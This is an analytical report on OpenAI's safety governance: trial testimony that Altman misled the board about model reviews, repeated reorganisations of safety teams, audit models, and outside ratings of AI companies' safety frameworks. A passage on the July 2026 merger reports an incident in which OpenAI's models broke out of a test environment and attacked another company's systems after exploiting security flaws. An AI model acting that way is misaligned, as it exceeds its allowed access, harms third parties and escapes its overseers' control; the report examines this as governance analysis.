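On many points, Sutskever's memo does not independently confirm Murati's account, because most or all of its screenshots came from her. He had not checked her claims with the other people they concerned, including Jason Kwon, the lawyer in the dispute over the skipped review. "It didn't occur to me," he testified, adding that he had since learned that second-hand knowledge calls for further investigation.

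Some of Sutskever's testimony was first-hand. He said that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. He also faulted Altman over an older dispute, in which Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought Altman should have refused outright, but Altman neither accepted nor refused. Murati's complaint about delayed decisions fits this account well.

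The directors' complaints came partly from their own dealings with Altman. McCauley told the court that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She described repeated crises that began with Altman's behaviour, and said the board was hearing that others had started to copy his dishonesty. Zilis said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without communicating with the directors. Outside court, Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information for years and sometimes lied outright, according to Fortune (2024). She also denied that a technical breakthrough had frightened the board into acting.

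### The deployment safety board

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint committee, the deployment safety board, to review new models before release. Three incidents involved it, and the evidence for each is different.

In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises this account from a book by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal. Published reports of McCauley's court testimony do not include the story, though some retellings attribute it to that testimony. The New Yorker's investigation, as relayed by Gizmodo, describes what looks like the same incident and says the false statement came to light when a director asked for documents showing the approvals. If that is right, this incident is the best-supported of the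 three, because the evidence includes records as well as memory.

Altman is less clearly responsible for Microsoft's early release in India. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, reporting on Campbell's testimony, calls the release one of the red flags that led the board to fire Altman. The directors' complaint was most plausibly about what they were told and when.

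The dispute between Altman and Murati concerned GPT-4 Turbo. After Altman told her that the lawyers saw no need for a review, she asked Kwon, who replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". A message written at the time would be better evidence than her memory. But the reply shows only that Kwon was puzzled, and Altman may have misunderstood an earlier conversation with him. It also doesn't show that the model went without a review. Sutskever, who had reported the dispute to the board, said under oath that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the committee or whether Altman had wanted it to.

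David Schizer, a law professor, told the jury that a board could not accept an unreviewed release and a false statement about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side paid Schizer $1,500 an hour, and its lawyers had asked him to assume that the release was unreviewed and the statement false. His principle is still sound, because a chief executive who can waive a review by misreporting what the company's lawyers said could do the same with a dangerous model.

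### What the verdict settled

On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had filed his lawsuit too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

OpenAI won the case, but the court didn't find that the company's former executives and directors were wrong, and the verdict didn't settle whether Altman had misled the board or whether any model had missed its review. A win for Musk might not have settled those questions either, since his claims were about breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

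### The case for Altman

Altman denied trying to deceive the board. He said he felt bad about the "misunderstandings" and described a breakdown of trust and a big difference of opinion. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he said, "I believe so." He also argued that only a for-profit structure could raise the money needed to build safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

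More than nine in ten employees signed the letter calling for Altman's return, which would be hard to explain if most of them had found the company unbearable to work for. But they had other reasons to sign, since they owned shares in OpenAI and the directors had given them little explanation and no convincing plan. Murati worked harder than almost anyone for Altman's return while believing that he had misled her. The letter shows that staff preferred Altman to the likely collapse of the company, but it doesn't show that they thought he managed it well.

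OpenAI also released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in these years, and by the time of the trial it was valued at $852 billion. A company in complete disorder could hardly have achieved this. Leaders who keep their options open may even suit research, but a safety review needs one clear answer about whether a model has passed.

After Altman's return, new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. By the new directors' account, it found that no safety concern had made it necessary to replace him. Sutskever had no reason to doubt the independence of the two directors in charge, though he was too far removed by then to judge the investigation itself. The finding addresses critics' belief that the board had discovered a dangerous technology, but not the board's stated complaint about Altman's candour.

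Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, gave the fullest defence of its safety work. He testified that about 200 people worked on safety and that, in his experience, OpenAI had not put profit ahead of it. He joined the board nine months after the dismissal, so he could describe the company's later practice but had not seen the disputed events. The committee was also an improvement. Altman had announced in 2024 that he would lead a new safety board, but within months he had left it and Kolter was in charge, as Fortune (2024) reported. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which also counts in the company's favour.

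Musk was a poor advocate for the alternative. He conceded that for-profit AI companies, including his own, xAI, create a safety risk. Campbell, his witness, said under cross-examination that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, though she called this a "speculative opinion". Joshua Achiam of OpenAI recalled telling Musk at a 2018 staff meeting that racing to build powerful AI would be reckless. Musk called him a jackass. Achiam, who has a stake of more than $50 million in OpenAI, also recalled that colleagues gave him a golden trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". So at least in 2018, staff rewarded people for raising safety concerns even when a founder did not.

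### How mixed messages could damage safety work

A model could be released untested if a chief executive told the launch team that the lawyers had waived a review, but told the safety team that the review would happen as usual. The launch team wouldn't book it, the safety team would wait for an invitation, and nobody apart from the chief executive would have done anything that looked wrong at the time. Several other problems could develop as people got used to working this way, and the testimony provides better evidence for some than for others.

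| Step | What the testimony supports | What is still inference |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders give people conflicting accounts | Murati and Sutskever each describe it from their own experience | How common it was |
| A review doesn't happen because each side thinks it has, or that nobody needs it | Altman gave Murati a reason to skip one, and she didn't believe it | That OpenAI ever missed a review this way |
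| Staff stop reporting problems | Sutskever hid his memo from Altman | That testers and junior researchers kept quiet as well |
| The board can't check what it hears | Directors say they could not rely on Altman's word | That better information would have led to safer decisions |
| A model does more harm | Nothing | All of it |

The GPT-4 Turbo dispute shows how easily somebody can break this chain. Murati could check with the lawyer because she was senior enough to question both men, and doing so probably took a few minutes. One of OpenAI's many new employees might have taken the chief executive's word.

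The only evidence that people stopped reporting problems concerns senior people. Sutskever's memo had a section on "subtle retaliation" against Murati for giving Altman feedback, but it was based on Murati's account, and Sutskever never spoke to the human resources executive who had sat in on her meetings with Altman. But Murati did give the feedback, and Jan Leike complained openly about his team's compute. Senior people at OpenAI seem to have spoken up often, so the more obvious problem was that little changed afterwards.

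The trouble at board level is the best documented. Because the directors didn't trust Altman, they gathered evidence in secret, mostly from one unhappy executive, and didn't check it with the others involved. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. When hundreds of employees demanded reasons, the directors had a file of second-hand complaints that they were unwilling to show. Within days the board lost its two most safety-minded independent members, a consequence the directors probably didn't intend, and Campbell testified that their replacements lacked the same kind of safety experience. A chief executive who keeps the board poorly informed can therefore weaken it both by hiding problems from it and by making its eventual response clumsy.

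### Poor management or different priorities?

A shortage of resources fits these events less well than the opening section's other two explanations for weak safety work. It may explain OpenAI's turn towards business, but a safety review mainly takes time, and no witness is reported to have blamed a missed review on a lack of money or chips.

Poor management is a good explanation for the disputes that had nothing to do with safety. Altman reportedly gave two researchers conflicting accounts of how the company would be run, and didn't answer Amodei's demands. Neither would have helped a leader speed up launches. If a leader handles safety reviews the same way as jobs and promotions, poor management can explain both without indifference to safety.

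But both mistakes about reviews favoured launching. Altman reportedly told the directors that three enhancements had passed review when only one had, and told Murati that a model could skip its review. A leader who was simply confused should sometimes insist on a review that isn't required, so the pattern points weakly towards a preference for speed. Two such mistakes would lean the same way half the time by chance, and nobody was collecting mistakes of the opposite kind, because directors who worry about safety don't complain about an unnecessary review.

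Campbell's testimony fits a change of priorities better than it fits poor management. She saw OpenAI focus less on research and more on products, and her job lost its purpose when the company dissolved her team. Leaders can make such a change openly and carry it out efficiently. When OpenAI's lawyers suggested that the mission needed huge amounts of compute, she replied that commercial products needed it but the mission might not. Better management would not resolve this disagreement about what the company should do.

 

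The two explanations can also work together. According to Murati, Altman told people what he thought they wanted to hear. A leader like that will promise safety researchers the time and chips they need and promise the product team its launch date. When the promises conflict, the leader usually keeps the one to the product team, even if both were sincere, because that team has customers, a deadline and revenue. This could be why OpenAI didn't fulfil its pledge of compute to its Superalignment team.

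If that is right, putting decisions in writing would help by forcing the leader to choose between the two promises while there was still time to object. If Altman instead mainly wanted to launch, he would put that in writing, and safety staff would at least know his priority. The deployment safety board's records would be the best way to tell which explanation is right. They should show which models the board reviewed, how long before release, and whether anyone asked it to hurry, but they do not appear to be public.

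## Should safety staff form a separate team or work inside research and product teams?

AI companies probably need most of their safety staff to work alongside the people who build the models, and a smaller, separate team that reports to different managers and can delay a release. The case for this mixture rests on reasoning and other industries' experience. OpenAI has tried several arrangements since 2024, but it changed them so often, and published so little about the disputes inside them, that its record doesn't show which worked best.

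### Two designs and a mixture

Staff in an independent safety function report outside the teams whose work they judge, so they can say that a model isn't ready without putting their own manager's targets at risk. If the launch team disagrees, an executive has to settle the dispute. Before leaving OpenAI in 2024, Mira Murati often had to settle such disputes between safety researchers and the commercial team, according to Fortune (2024).

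However, a separate team may hear about a model late. Fortune's sources said OpenAI's staff had nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch. By that stage a developer has already chosen the training data and the rewards, so testers can realistically ask for a filter or a delay, but not for a different model. Colleagues who meet the safety team only in the last week of a project will also tend to see the team as an obstacle.

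Embedded safety staff work inside research or product teams and report to their leaders. They can object to a risky training method on the day someone suggests it, when changing it might take an afternoon rather than a month. But the manager who sets their pay also wants the model released. A disagreement may go no further than that manager, leaving no record that anyone objected.

A mixed design embeds most safety staff in research and product teams but keeps a separate group to check their work. Suppose a company puts 20 safety researchers in the team that trains its next model, and has three reviewers who report to a committee of the board. The researchers design the tests and fix the problems they find. The reviewers see the original results, and only they can approve a launch or an exception to the rules. Investigators proposed a check of this kind for NASA after the Columbia accident,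 in the form of an independent technical authority. But three reviewers can't know the model as well as the 20 researchers do, so they depend on the researchers being frank.

Where safety staff sit and whom they report to are separate decisions, although people arguing about OpenAI often treat them as one. A researcher can attend the training team's meetings and use its code while a manager outside that team sets the researcher's pay. A safety team with its own name and budget isn't independent if its head reports to the person who sets the launch date.

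### The three lines of defence

Banks and many other large companies divide the management of risk among three groups, known as the three lines of defence. The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. The researcher Jonas Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out how an AI company could adopt it. For the release of a new model, it might look like this:

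| Line of defence | Who belongs to it | What they do for a release |
|---|---|---|
| Builders | Research leads and product managers | Test the model, add safeguards and take responsibility for the risk |
| Risk staff | Risk, legal and compliance teams | Write the rule that someone must test the final version, help the builders follow it and challenge weak results |
| Internal auditors | A team that reports to the board | Check that the tests happened as recorded, look for risks the others missed and tell the directors |

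Suppose the builders save time by testing an early version of each model and recording the results as the final version's. The risk staff should notice, but they may see only a summary that the builders wrote. An auditor who opened the original files for one launch in five, chosen at random, would have a 74% chance of catching the shortcut within six launches. A company that releases only a few major models a year could take two years to reach six launches, and it has so few that it might as well audit them all.

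Schuett argues that dividing the work like this exposes risks that nobody covers, for instance because two teams each assume the other is handling them. It should also expose safeguards that seem adequate but don't work, which Schuett considers one of the best arguments for the model. The auditors also give the board a source of information other than the executives it oversees. OpenAI's directors needed one in 2023, when they relied on screenshots from one unhappy executive. An internal auditor with access to the records could have told them which models had passed review.

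The model has many critics. In a 2015 critique that Schuett discusses, Arndorfer and Minto found that risk staff in banks were often too close to the people making the profits and lacked the expertise to challenge them. Others complain that the model creates a false sense of security, because sharing responsibility among several people leaves nobody really in charge. In some industries, internal auditors have a reputation for stepping in too late or siding with management. Schuett replies that these faults come from how companies set up the model.

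That may be true, but it makes the model hard to test, since a defender can blame any failure on the way a company applied it. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the model reduces risk. The nearest evidence covers only internal audit. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, but this is a measure of perceptions, not accidents. It would also be hard to compare banks that use the model with banks that don't, because nearly all of them use it. In a 2021 survey of audit chiefs in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 96% of financial institutions had adopted it.

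As far as Schuett could tell in 2022, neither the big technology companies nor research labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind had adopted the three lines of defense model. The big companies had internal auditors, but they often neglected the risks that AI poses to society. The labs usually had no internal auditors, and a follow-up paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), argues for hiring them.

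Schuett also advises against relabelling a technical safety team as the risk staff, because such teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. A researcher who studies how to make models honest may never have agreed to police a launch. Some of OpenAI's safety teams were not there to restrain the company, although much of the argument about them assumes they were.

### Two small teams close

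OpenAI's safety staff were already leaving before most of the reorganisations. In August 2024, three months after the company dissolved its Superalignment team, former researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI roughly as capable as people in all areas) and that only about 16 remained. He thought staff were giving up one by one.

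The OpenAI director Zico Kolter described about 200 safety staff in court in 2026, but he was counting much more than AGI safety. According to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, his list included teams that build guardrails, write the specification for models' behaviour and carry out investigations. Comparing his total with the earlier figure therefore doesn't show that the work grew twelvefold.

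In October 2024 OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team. Miles Brundage, who led the team, wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that he had advised executives and the board on how prepared the company and the world were for more capable AI. His teams had also started OpenAI's external red-teaming programme and led the work on its first few system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. He was leaving because he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish, and because he thought he had already told the leadership much of what it needed to do. He wrote that no frontier developer was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would disagree.

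OpenAI moved the team's economists under its new chief economist and spread the rest across other teams. Rosie Campbell left soon afterwards, telling colleagues she couldn't see a place for herself to continue that kind of work there. A company that reassigns everyone on a team can still lose the team's work if the people who cared about it leave.

Brundage arranged for some of the team's projects to go to a new Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. That team lasted about 16 months. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam its "chief futurist". Achiam left OpenAI in July. A project that began under Brundage could therefore have had three owners in less than two years.

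OpenAI's Mission Alignment team mainly helped explain the company's mission to employees and the public, according to Data Phoenix, though it was also supposed to keep the company's operations consistent with that mission. Gizmodo overstated the team's role by describing it as the apparent successor to Superalignment. The AGI Readiness team was closer to a safety check, but it could only advise. Closing either team probably removed a critic from some meetings, but it didn't remove anyone who could stop a launch, so the two closures provide little evidence about whether a separate safety team works.

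### Safety moves under research

The July 2026 reorganisation affected far more people. It put OpenAI's safety teams under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems for about two years, told staff he was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head under Glaese.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave his reasons in a memo seen by Maxwell Zeff of Wired. He wrote that the company was training models much faster and had greatly shortened its release cycles, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Chen also wanted safety staff to influence decisions earlier.

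Chen has a point about speed, because a separate team can lose time at the start of each project. Suppose it needs two weeks to hear about a new model, get access and set up its tests. If the company takes six months to develop each model, the team misses about 8% of the development time. If the company takes six weeks, the team misses a third, and may still be writing up one model when the next arrives. Safety staff who already work with the developers lose hardly any of that time.

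Critics reply that safety staff also have to resist the developers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* accepts the case for involving safety staff early but asks who can push back when the safest decision conflicts with a release. Faster launches add to this worry because a team that releases a model every six weeks is always close to a deadline.

Chen's argument supports involving safety staff early. It gives much less reason to change whom they report to, because they could have had early access to models and a place in planning meetings while still reporting to someone outside research. A defender of the merger could say that formal access isn't enough, and that researchers pay more attention to colleagues who share their boss. Glaese also came from alignment, so she presumably understands the safety work better than most research executives would. A single leader of both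 groups can tell researchers to wait, but can also settle disagreements between the groups privately, whereas two leaders would have had to take them to someone more senior.

Stan points out that it was also the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Either the earlier merger didn't achieve what the company wanted or someone had partly undone it, and Chen doesn't explain which in the published remarks.

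The merger came in the same month as the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked another company's systems. Wired described the alignment teams as in the middle of a messy reorganisation at the time, according to Axios. But OpenAI's technical report, covered in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), acknowledged that the company had failed to act on several earlier signs that models were exploiting security flaws. Some of these signs probably came before the merger, so the old structure may have missed them too.

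### Was the Preparedness team disbanded?

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in October 2023 to assess catastrophic risks from its models. The team originally covered persuasion, cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and models that copy or adapt themselves, according to Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026).

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and given the team's duties to senior staff in other teams. The change was reportedly part of a "streamlining" process (Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). Infobae's summary of the report linked it to Altman's request that employees concentrate on ChatGPT and the company's other central goals. Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic to lead the team,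 would now work on AI that can improve itself.

OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson told several outlets that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that the Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

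Both sides agree that OpenAI divides responsibility by subject, with different people in charge of biological and cyber risks. They disagree about whether those people still form a team. They may partly be disagreeing about what the word "team" means, because OpenAI has described the work in similar terms before. In April 2025 a spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that several teams shared the preparedness work, but a year later Kolter still listed a preparedness team in court.

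Splitting safety work across teams lets an expert on viruses sit with other biologists, who will notice a bad test sooner than a general risk team would. But risks that cross team boundaries can be missed. The Hugging Face incident involved both hacking skill and models acting outside their instructions, so the people who study hacking and the people who study self-directed models could each have thought it was the other group's responsibility. Constantin argues that no single team now has the whole picture. Jain has it, at least formally. Whether that is enough depends on whether somebody under Jain has time to combine the separate assessments, or whether they are first brought together in a launch document the night before a decision.

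OpenAI's statement also left out persuasion. The list may not have been complete, but a division of work like this tends to drop subjects that don't clearly belong to any team.

### Independent of a team, employed by the company

Safety researchers who report outside the launch team still work for the company, which can dismiss them. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They then published an open letter to the board and the company's safety committees, asking OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to protect open discussion of safety. They warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking up. OpenAI's research leaders replied that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information, that the breach went beyond what the letter described, and that the company had never dismissed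 anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

Outsiders can't tell who is right because the evidence is confidential. Colleagues may not be able to tell either, and a cautious one might say less whatever the real reason for the dismissal was. Moving safety staff to a different department wouldn't change this. Having them report to the board might help a little, if the company needed the directors' consent to dismiss them.

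People from outside the company have less to fear than its employees. That November, OpenAI let in assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the arrangement, which covers conflicts of interest, disputes and what the assessors may publish. This is closer to the mixed design than anything OpenAI had before, because the assessors work on site but are employed by other organisations.

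David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI that autumn, went further and argued that developers should work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*). If he is right, a company that embeds its safety staff and drops the separate check removes a layer of protection, however good those staff are.

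### What reorganising costs

Even a sensible new structure takes time to work. People have to find out who now runs a test, get permission to use the systems and learn what a new manager cares about. If a company reorganises often enough, its staff have to keep repeating this work and the company rarely gets the benefit of the new structure.

OpenAI's Preparedness team has had at least three heads in under three years. The company moved Aleksander Mądry to work on AI reasoning in July 2024, at most nine months after the team began. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela then led the team for about eight months before moving to an internship in the company's healthcare work. Scandinaro arrived in 2026 and, according to the Financial Times, led the team for at most seven months. If a new head needs three months to learn which tests exist and what the company has promised, an eight-month term leaves five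 months to do the job with that knowledge.

A new head also needs time to gain enough standing to win arguments. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry was at one point the only person in a safety role with any real power. This is one anonymous opinion, but the situation it describes resembles what happened to the Superalignment team after it lost Ilya Sutskever.

Some turnover was deliberate. In 2025 OpenAI set a one-year term for the chair of its Safety Advisory Group, the staff committee that makes recommendations on safeguards, to balance experience with fresh views. Rotation can stop a chair from growing too comfortable with the launch teams. It works better when the people around the chair stay, and at OpenAI many didn't. The board's Safety and Security Committee included five technical and security leaders when it started in May 2024. By April 2025, only two of them still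 held the same or similar jobs.

Between July and October 2026 the company lost at least eight people from safety and ethics work: Heidecke, Achiam, Robinson, the three dismissed researchers, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the advisory group. Eight out of about 200 isn't many for a technology company, but five had been leaders, and leaders know things that nobody writes down, such as why the company set a threshold where it did or which test gave a false alarm last time. Some employees see the repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). There is no good evidence that the eight left for a shared reason.

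Unclear ownership may do the most damage, because nobody notices it until a task fails. Another former employee told Obsolete that they could never tell what OpenAI had promised on safety, whether it had kept the promise or who was working on it. A company could prevent much of this with little effort by listing every safety commitment with the job title of the person responsible and the date someone last carried it out. It could also treat a reorganisation as unfinished until every commitment had someone responsible for it, so that it would notice a test without an owner before the next launch.

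Companies still sometimes have good reason to reorganise. OpenAI has grown so fast that a structure designed for it in 2024 would hardly fit in 2026, and Boeing made its certification staff more independent by reorganising them. Frequent change does the most harm to a separate safety team, which relies on settled rules and familiar colleagues to get its objections acted on. Embedded staff can at least keep working with the same developers when the managers above them change.

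### Evidence that would decide between the designs

The most useful comparison of the designs would look at how many problems safety staff found before a launch and how many were discovered afterwards. It would need to record when each problem was found, because finding a fault during training is more useful than finding it the day before release. It would also need to show whether anything changed as a result.

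Counting objections alone would be misleading, because embedded staff who object less often than a separate team did may be fixing problems early, as Chen hopes, or may have stopped arguing, as the critics fear. A company could find out by asking all its safety researchers, anonymously and before each launch, how likely a serious incident is in the next three months. If the embedded staff are just as worried but object less, they are keeping quiet. If they are less worried and fewer incidents follow, integration is working.

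Another test would be to plant a harmless fault in a model, tell only the auditors, and record how long it takes someone to report it and whether the launch stops. Schuett doubts that anyone can run randomised trials of organisational changes, but the experiments in Chile and Bangladesh suggest that this is too pessimistic. A large developer could embed safety staff in a randomly chosen half of its teams for six months. The trial would detect only a big difference, because there would be only a few dozen teams and their members talk to each other, but both sides in this argument expect a big difference.

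If any developer has done this, it hasn't published the results. Companies announce new structures and reporters learn of departures, but objections and the answers to them stay in internal messages. In April 2025, OpenAI's updated safety framework described the Safety Advisory Group's role without naming its members, so outsiders couldn't tell which members worked for the teams they were judging.

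Even with more disclosure about 2026, it would be hard to isolate the merger's effect on safety. In the months around the merger, OpenAI's models became much more capable, its researchers spent far more time on safety, and the company paused some training and let in outside assessors. If incidents become rarer in 2027, any of these changes could be the reason.

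## Do AI companies organised differently do better or worse safety work?

Anthropic and OpenAI have written down more about how they make safety decisions than Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have, and they score higher in outside ratings. It is much less certain that their safety work is better, because the ratings mostly assess documents. Other evidence fairly consistently ranks xAI's safety work below that of the other four, but it doesn't show that organisational structure is the cause.

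### Who can stop a release

Executives seem to make the final decision on releases at all five companies. The companies differ in how clearly their rules name those executives and in whether anyone can overrule them.

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on releases. The officer also had to make sure that the policy got enough resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no other company among the 12 it assessed that described such a post in detail. But an officer who approves a release isn't an independent check on it, and the policy didn't make clear whether the officer's job was to make decisions or to challenge them.

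OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders decide. The leaders can overrule the group or act without it, but a committee of the board can reverse their decision.

Google DeepMind's rules have become vaguer. An earlier version of its framework named three internal councils, while the September 2025 version mentions only an "appropriate governance function". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement (*AI Safety Index*, 2026). Meta's framework mentions a leadership team and gives the board no power over releases. xAI, which Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought in February 2026, doesn't say who decides.

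| Company | Final decision on a release | Who leads safety | How staff can object | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy) | A co-founder leads much of it | Public policy, with anonymous reports | 46 |
| OpenAI | Executives, whom a board committee can reverse | A head of safety under the vice president of research and safety | Public policy, with an outside reporting line | 28 |
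| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "governance function" | No executive risk officer in the framework | Google's code of conduct, but no public policy | 40 |
| Meta | A leadership team | A Director of Alignment and Risk is among those who receive reports of danger | A policy that only staff can read | 9 |
| xAI | Nobody named | No evidence of a substantial safety team | A promise of protection, but no public policy | 0 |

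These rules mainly cover releases, but a company can use a powerful model internally for months without releasing it. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had no plans to release a model that its staff were using heavily for coding and generating data. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. A veto over launches may therefore come too late to cover a model's first use for real work.

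A company also no longer always decides for itself whether to delay a release. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati report that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners, at a time when the US government wanted to review new models before release.

### Who leads safety, and for how long

According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish, a founder of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that he leads much of its safety work. Like nearly all of the company's senior leaders, he presumably reports to its president, Daniela Amodei. Colleagues can't easily ignore or dismiss a founder. A founder also owns a large stake in the company and has more reason than most to believe that it is doing the right thing.

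OpenAI's head of safety has less standing. The post ranks below a research executive and changed hands in July 2026. At Meta, staff reports of catastrophic danger are supposed to go to the Director of Alignment and Risk, an internal governance group and the chief AI officer, who is also in charge of building the models. Meta was still writing this protocol in mid-2026.

OpenAI has often changed the leaders of its safety teams, but nobody seems to have tracked the same posts at the other companies. OpenAI may look less stable partly because reporters watch it more closely. xAI is the other company with visible turnover. Many of its employees announced in February 2026 that they were leaving (Axios *AI+*, 2026).

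### How staff can object

The Future of Life Institute graded each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, and gave zero wherever it found no information. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. Google's policy isn't public, but the company described it in a survey.

The averages don't show some useful differences between the companies. Only Anthropic got credit for letting staff exchange messages with investigators anonymously, which matters because investigators usually need to ask questions. But Anthropic got no credit for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, where OpenAI and Google got full marks. No company promised to watch for retaliation in the year after an investigation.

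A company with a good policy may still treat its staff badly. The institute's reviewers thought that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta fell short of their own policies. They criticised Meta most harshly, which had enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. A lack of known cases is hard to interpret, because staff may have nothing to complain about or may be afraid to complain.

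### Chinese developers

Much less is public about Chinese developers. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have published no safety framework, so outsiders can't tell who decides on a release or who could object. Only Z.ai answered the institute's survey, and it skipped the whistleblowing questions. It said it has an unpublished strategy for the most extreme risks and keeps records of all internal use of its models for at least 30 days. Alibaba has one safety team for its Qwen models and another in its security division.

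China also has no legal framework for protecting people who report AI dangers, so a company there has less reason to publish a policy. These companies' low grades therefore mostly reflect how little they disclose. Their models are easier to examine than their management, because all three companies let anyone download and test the models. Mistral, a French company, also discloses little. It has no published framework and came last in the 2026 Index.

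### How a promise becomes a percentage

SaferAI, the non-profit that did the study of 12 frameworks, scored each framework on 65 criteria. A company gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the practice, 25% for a sketchy description, 50% for a decent one with important gaps and 75% for substantial detail. Wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may". One researcher scored the criteria on risk governance, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

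Risk governance makes up a quarter of the total score. It covers who makes decisions, who challenges them, audits, the board, culture and what the company tells outsiders. The median governance score was 20%, with scores ranging from 7% for the Canadian company Cohere to 49% for Anthropic. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would have scored 75%, so most of the good practices already appear in at least one company's framework.

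The companies scored worse on culture, with 8 of the 12 getting 10% or lower. The higher scores are not very reassuring. xAI got 50% partly because its framework says the company may survey employees about future developments in AI, and Anthropic got the same score for promising regular training in information security. Neither promise shows whether a tester who found a problem would tell anyone.

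SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, which then ranked third overall and second on governance. The study discloses this, and G42 may well deserve its rank, but the result suggests that a company can raise its score by learning what the graders look for.

The AI Safety Index relies more on people's judgement. Seven experts read evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing to governance, and grade the companies from A to F in the areas they know. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute averages the experts' grades for each area, then averages the six areas. The latest edition covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, which comes mostly from public documents, plus a 35-question survey. In the table, 4 is an A and 0 is an F. The figures for 2025 come from the institute's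 *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Framework study, overall | Framework study, governance | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 | Index 2026, governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 2.67 | 2.66 | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 2.08 | 2.01 | C- |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |

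Both ratings put Anthropic and OpenAI on top but differ on the order of the other three companies. On governance, SaferAI's framework study scores xAI slightly above Meta and Google DeepMind, while the Index ranks it last. The order differs mainly because SaferAI read only the frameworks, while the Index also counts research, test results and incidents.

### Do the ratings reward paperwork?

SaferAI acknowledges that it may overrate a company that promises much but does little, or underrate one that does more than it publishes. The Future of Life Institute says it can't always tell whether a company has poor safety practices or just discloses too little about its practices, and that its method may undervalue safety culture.

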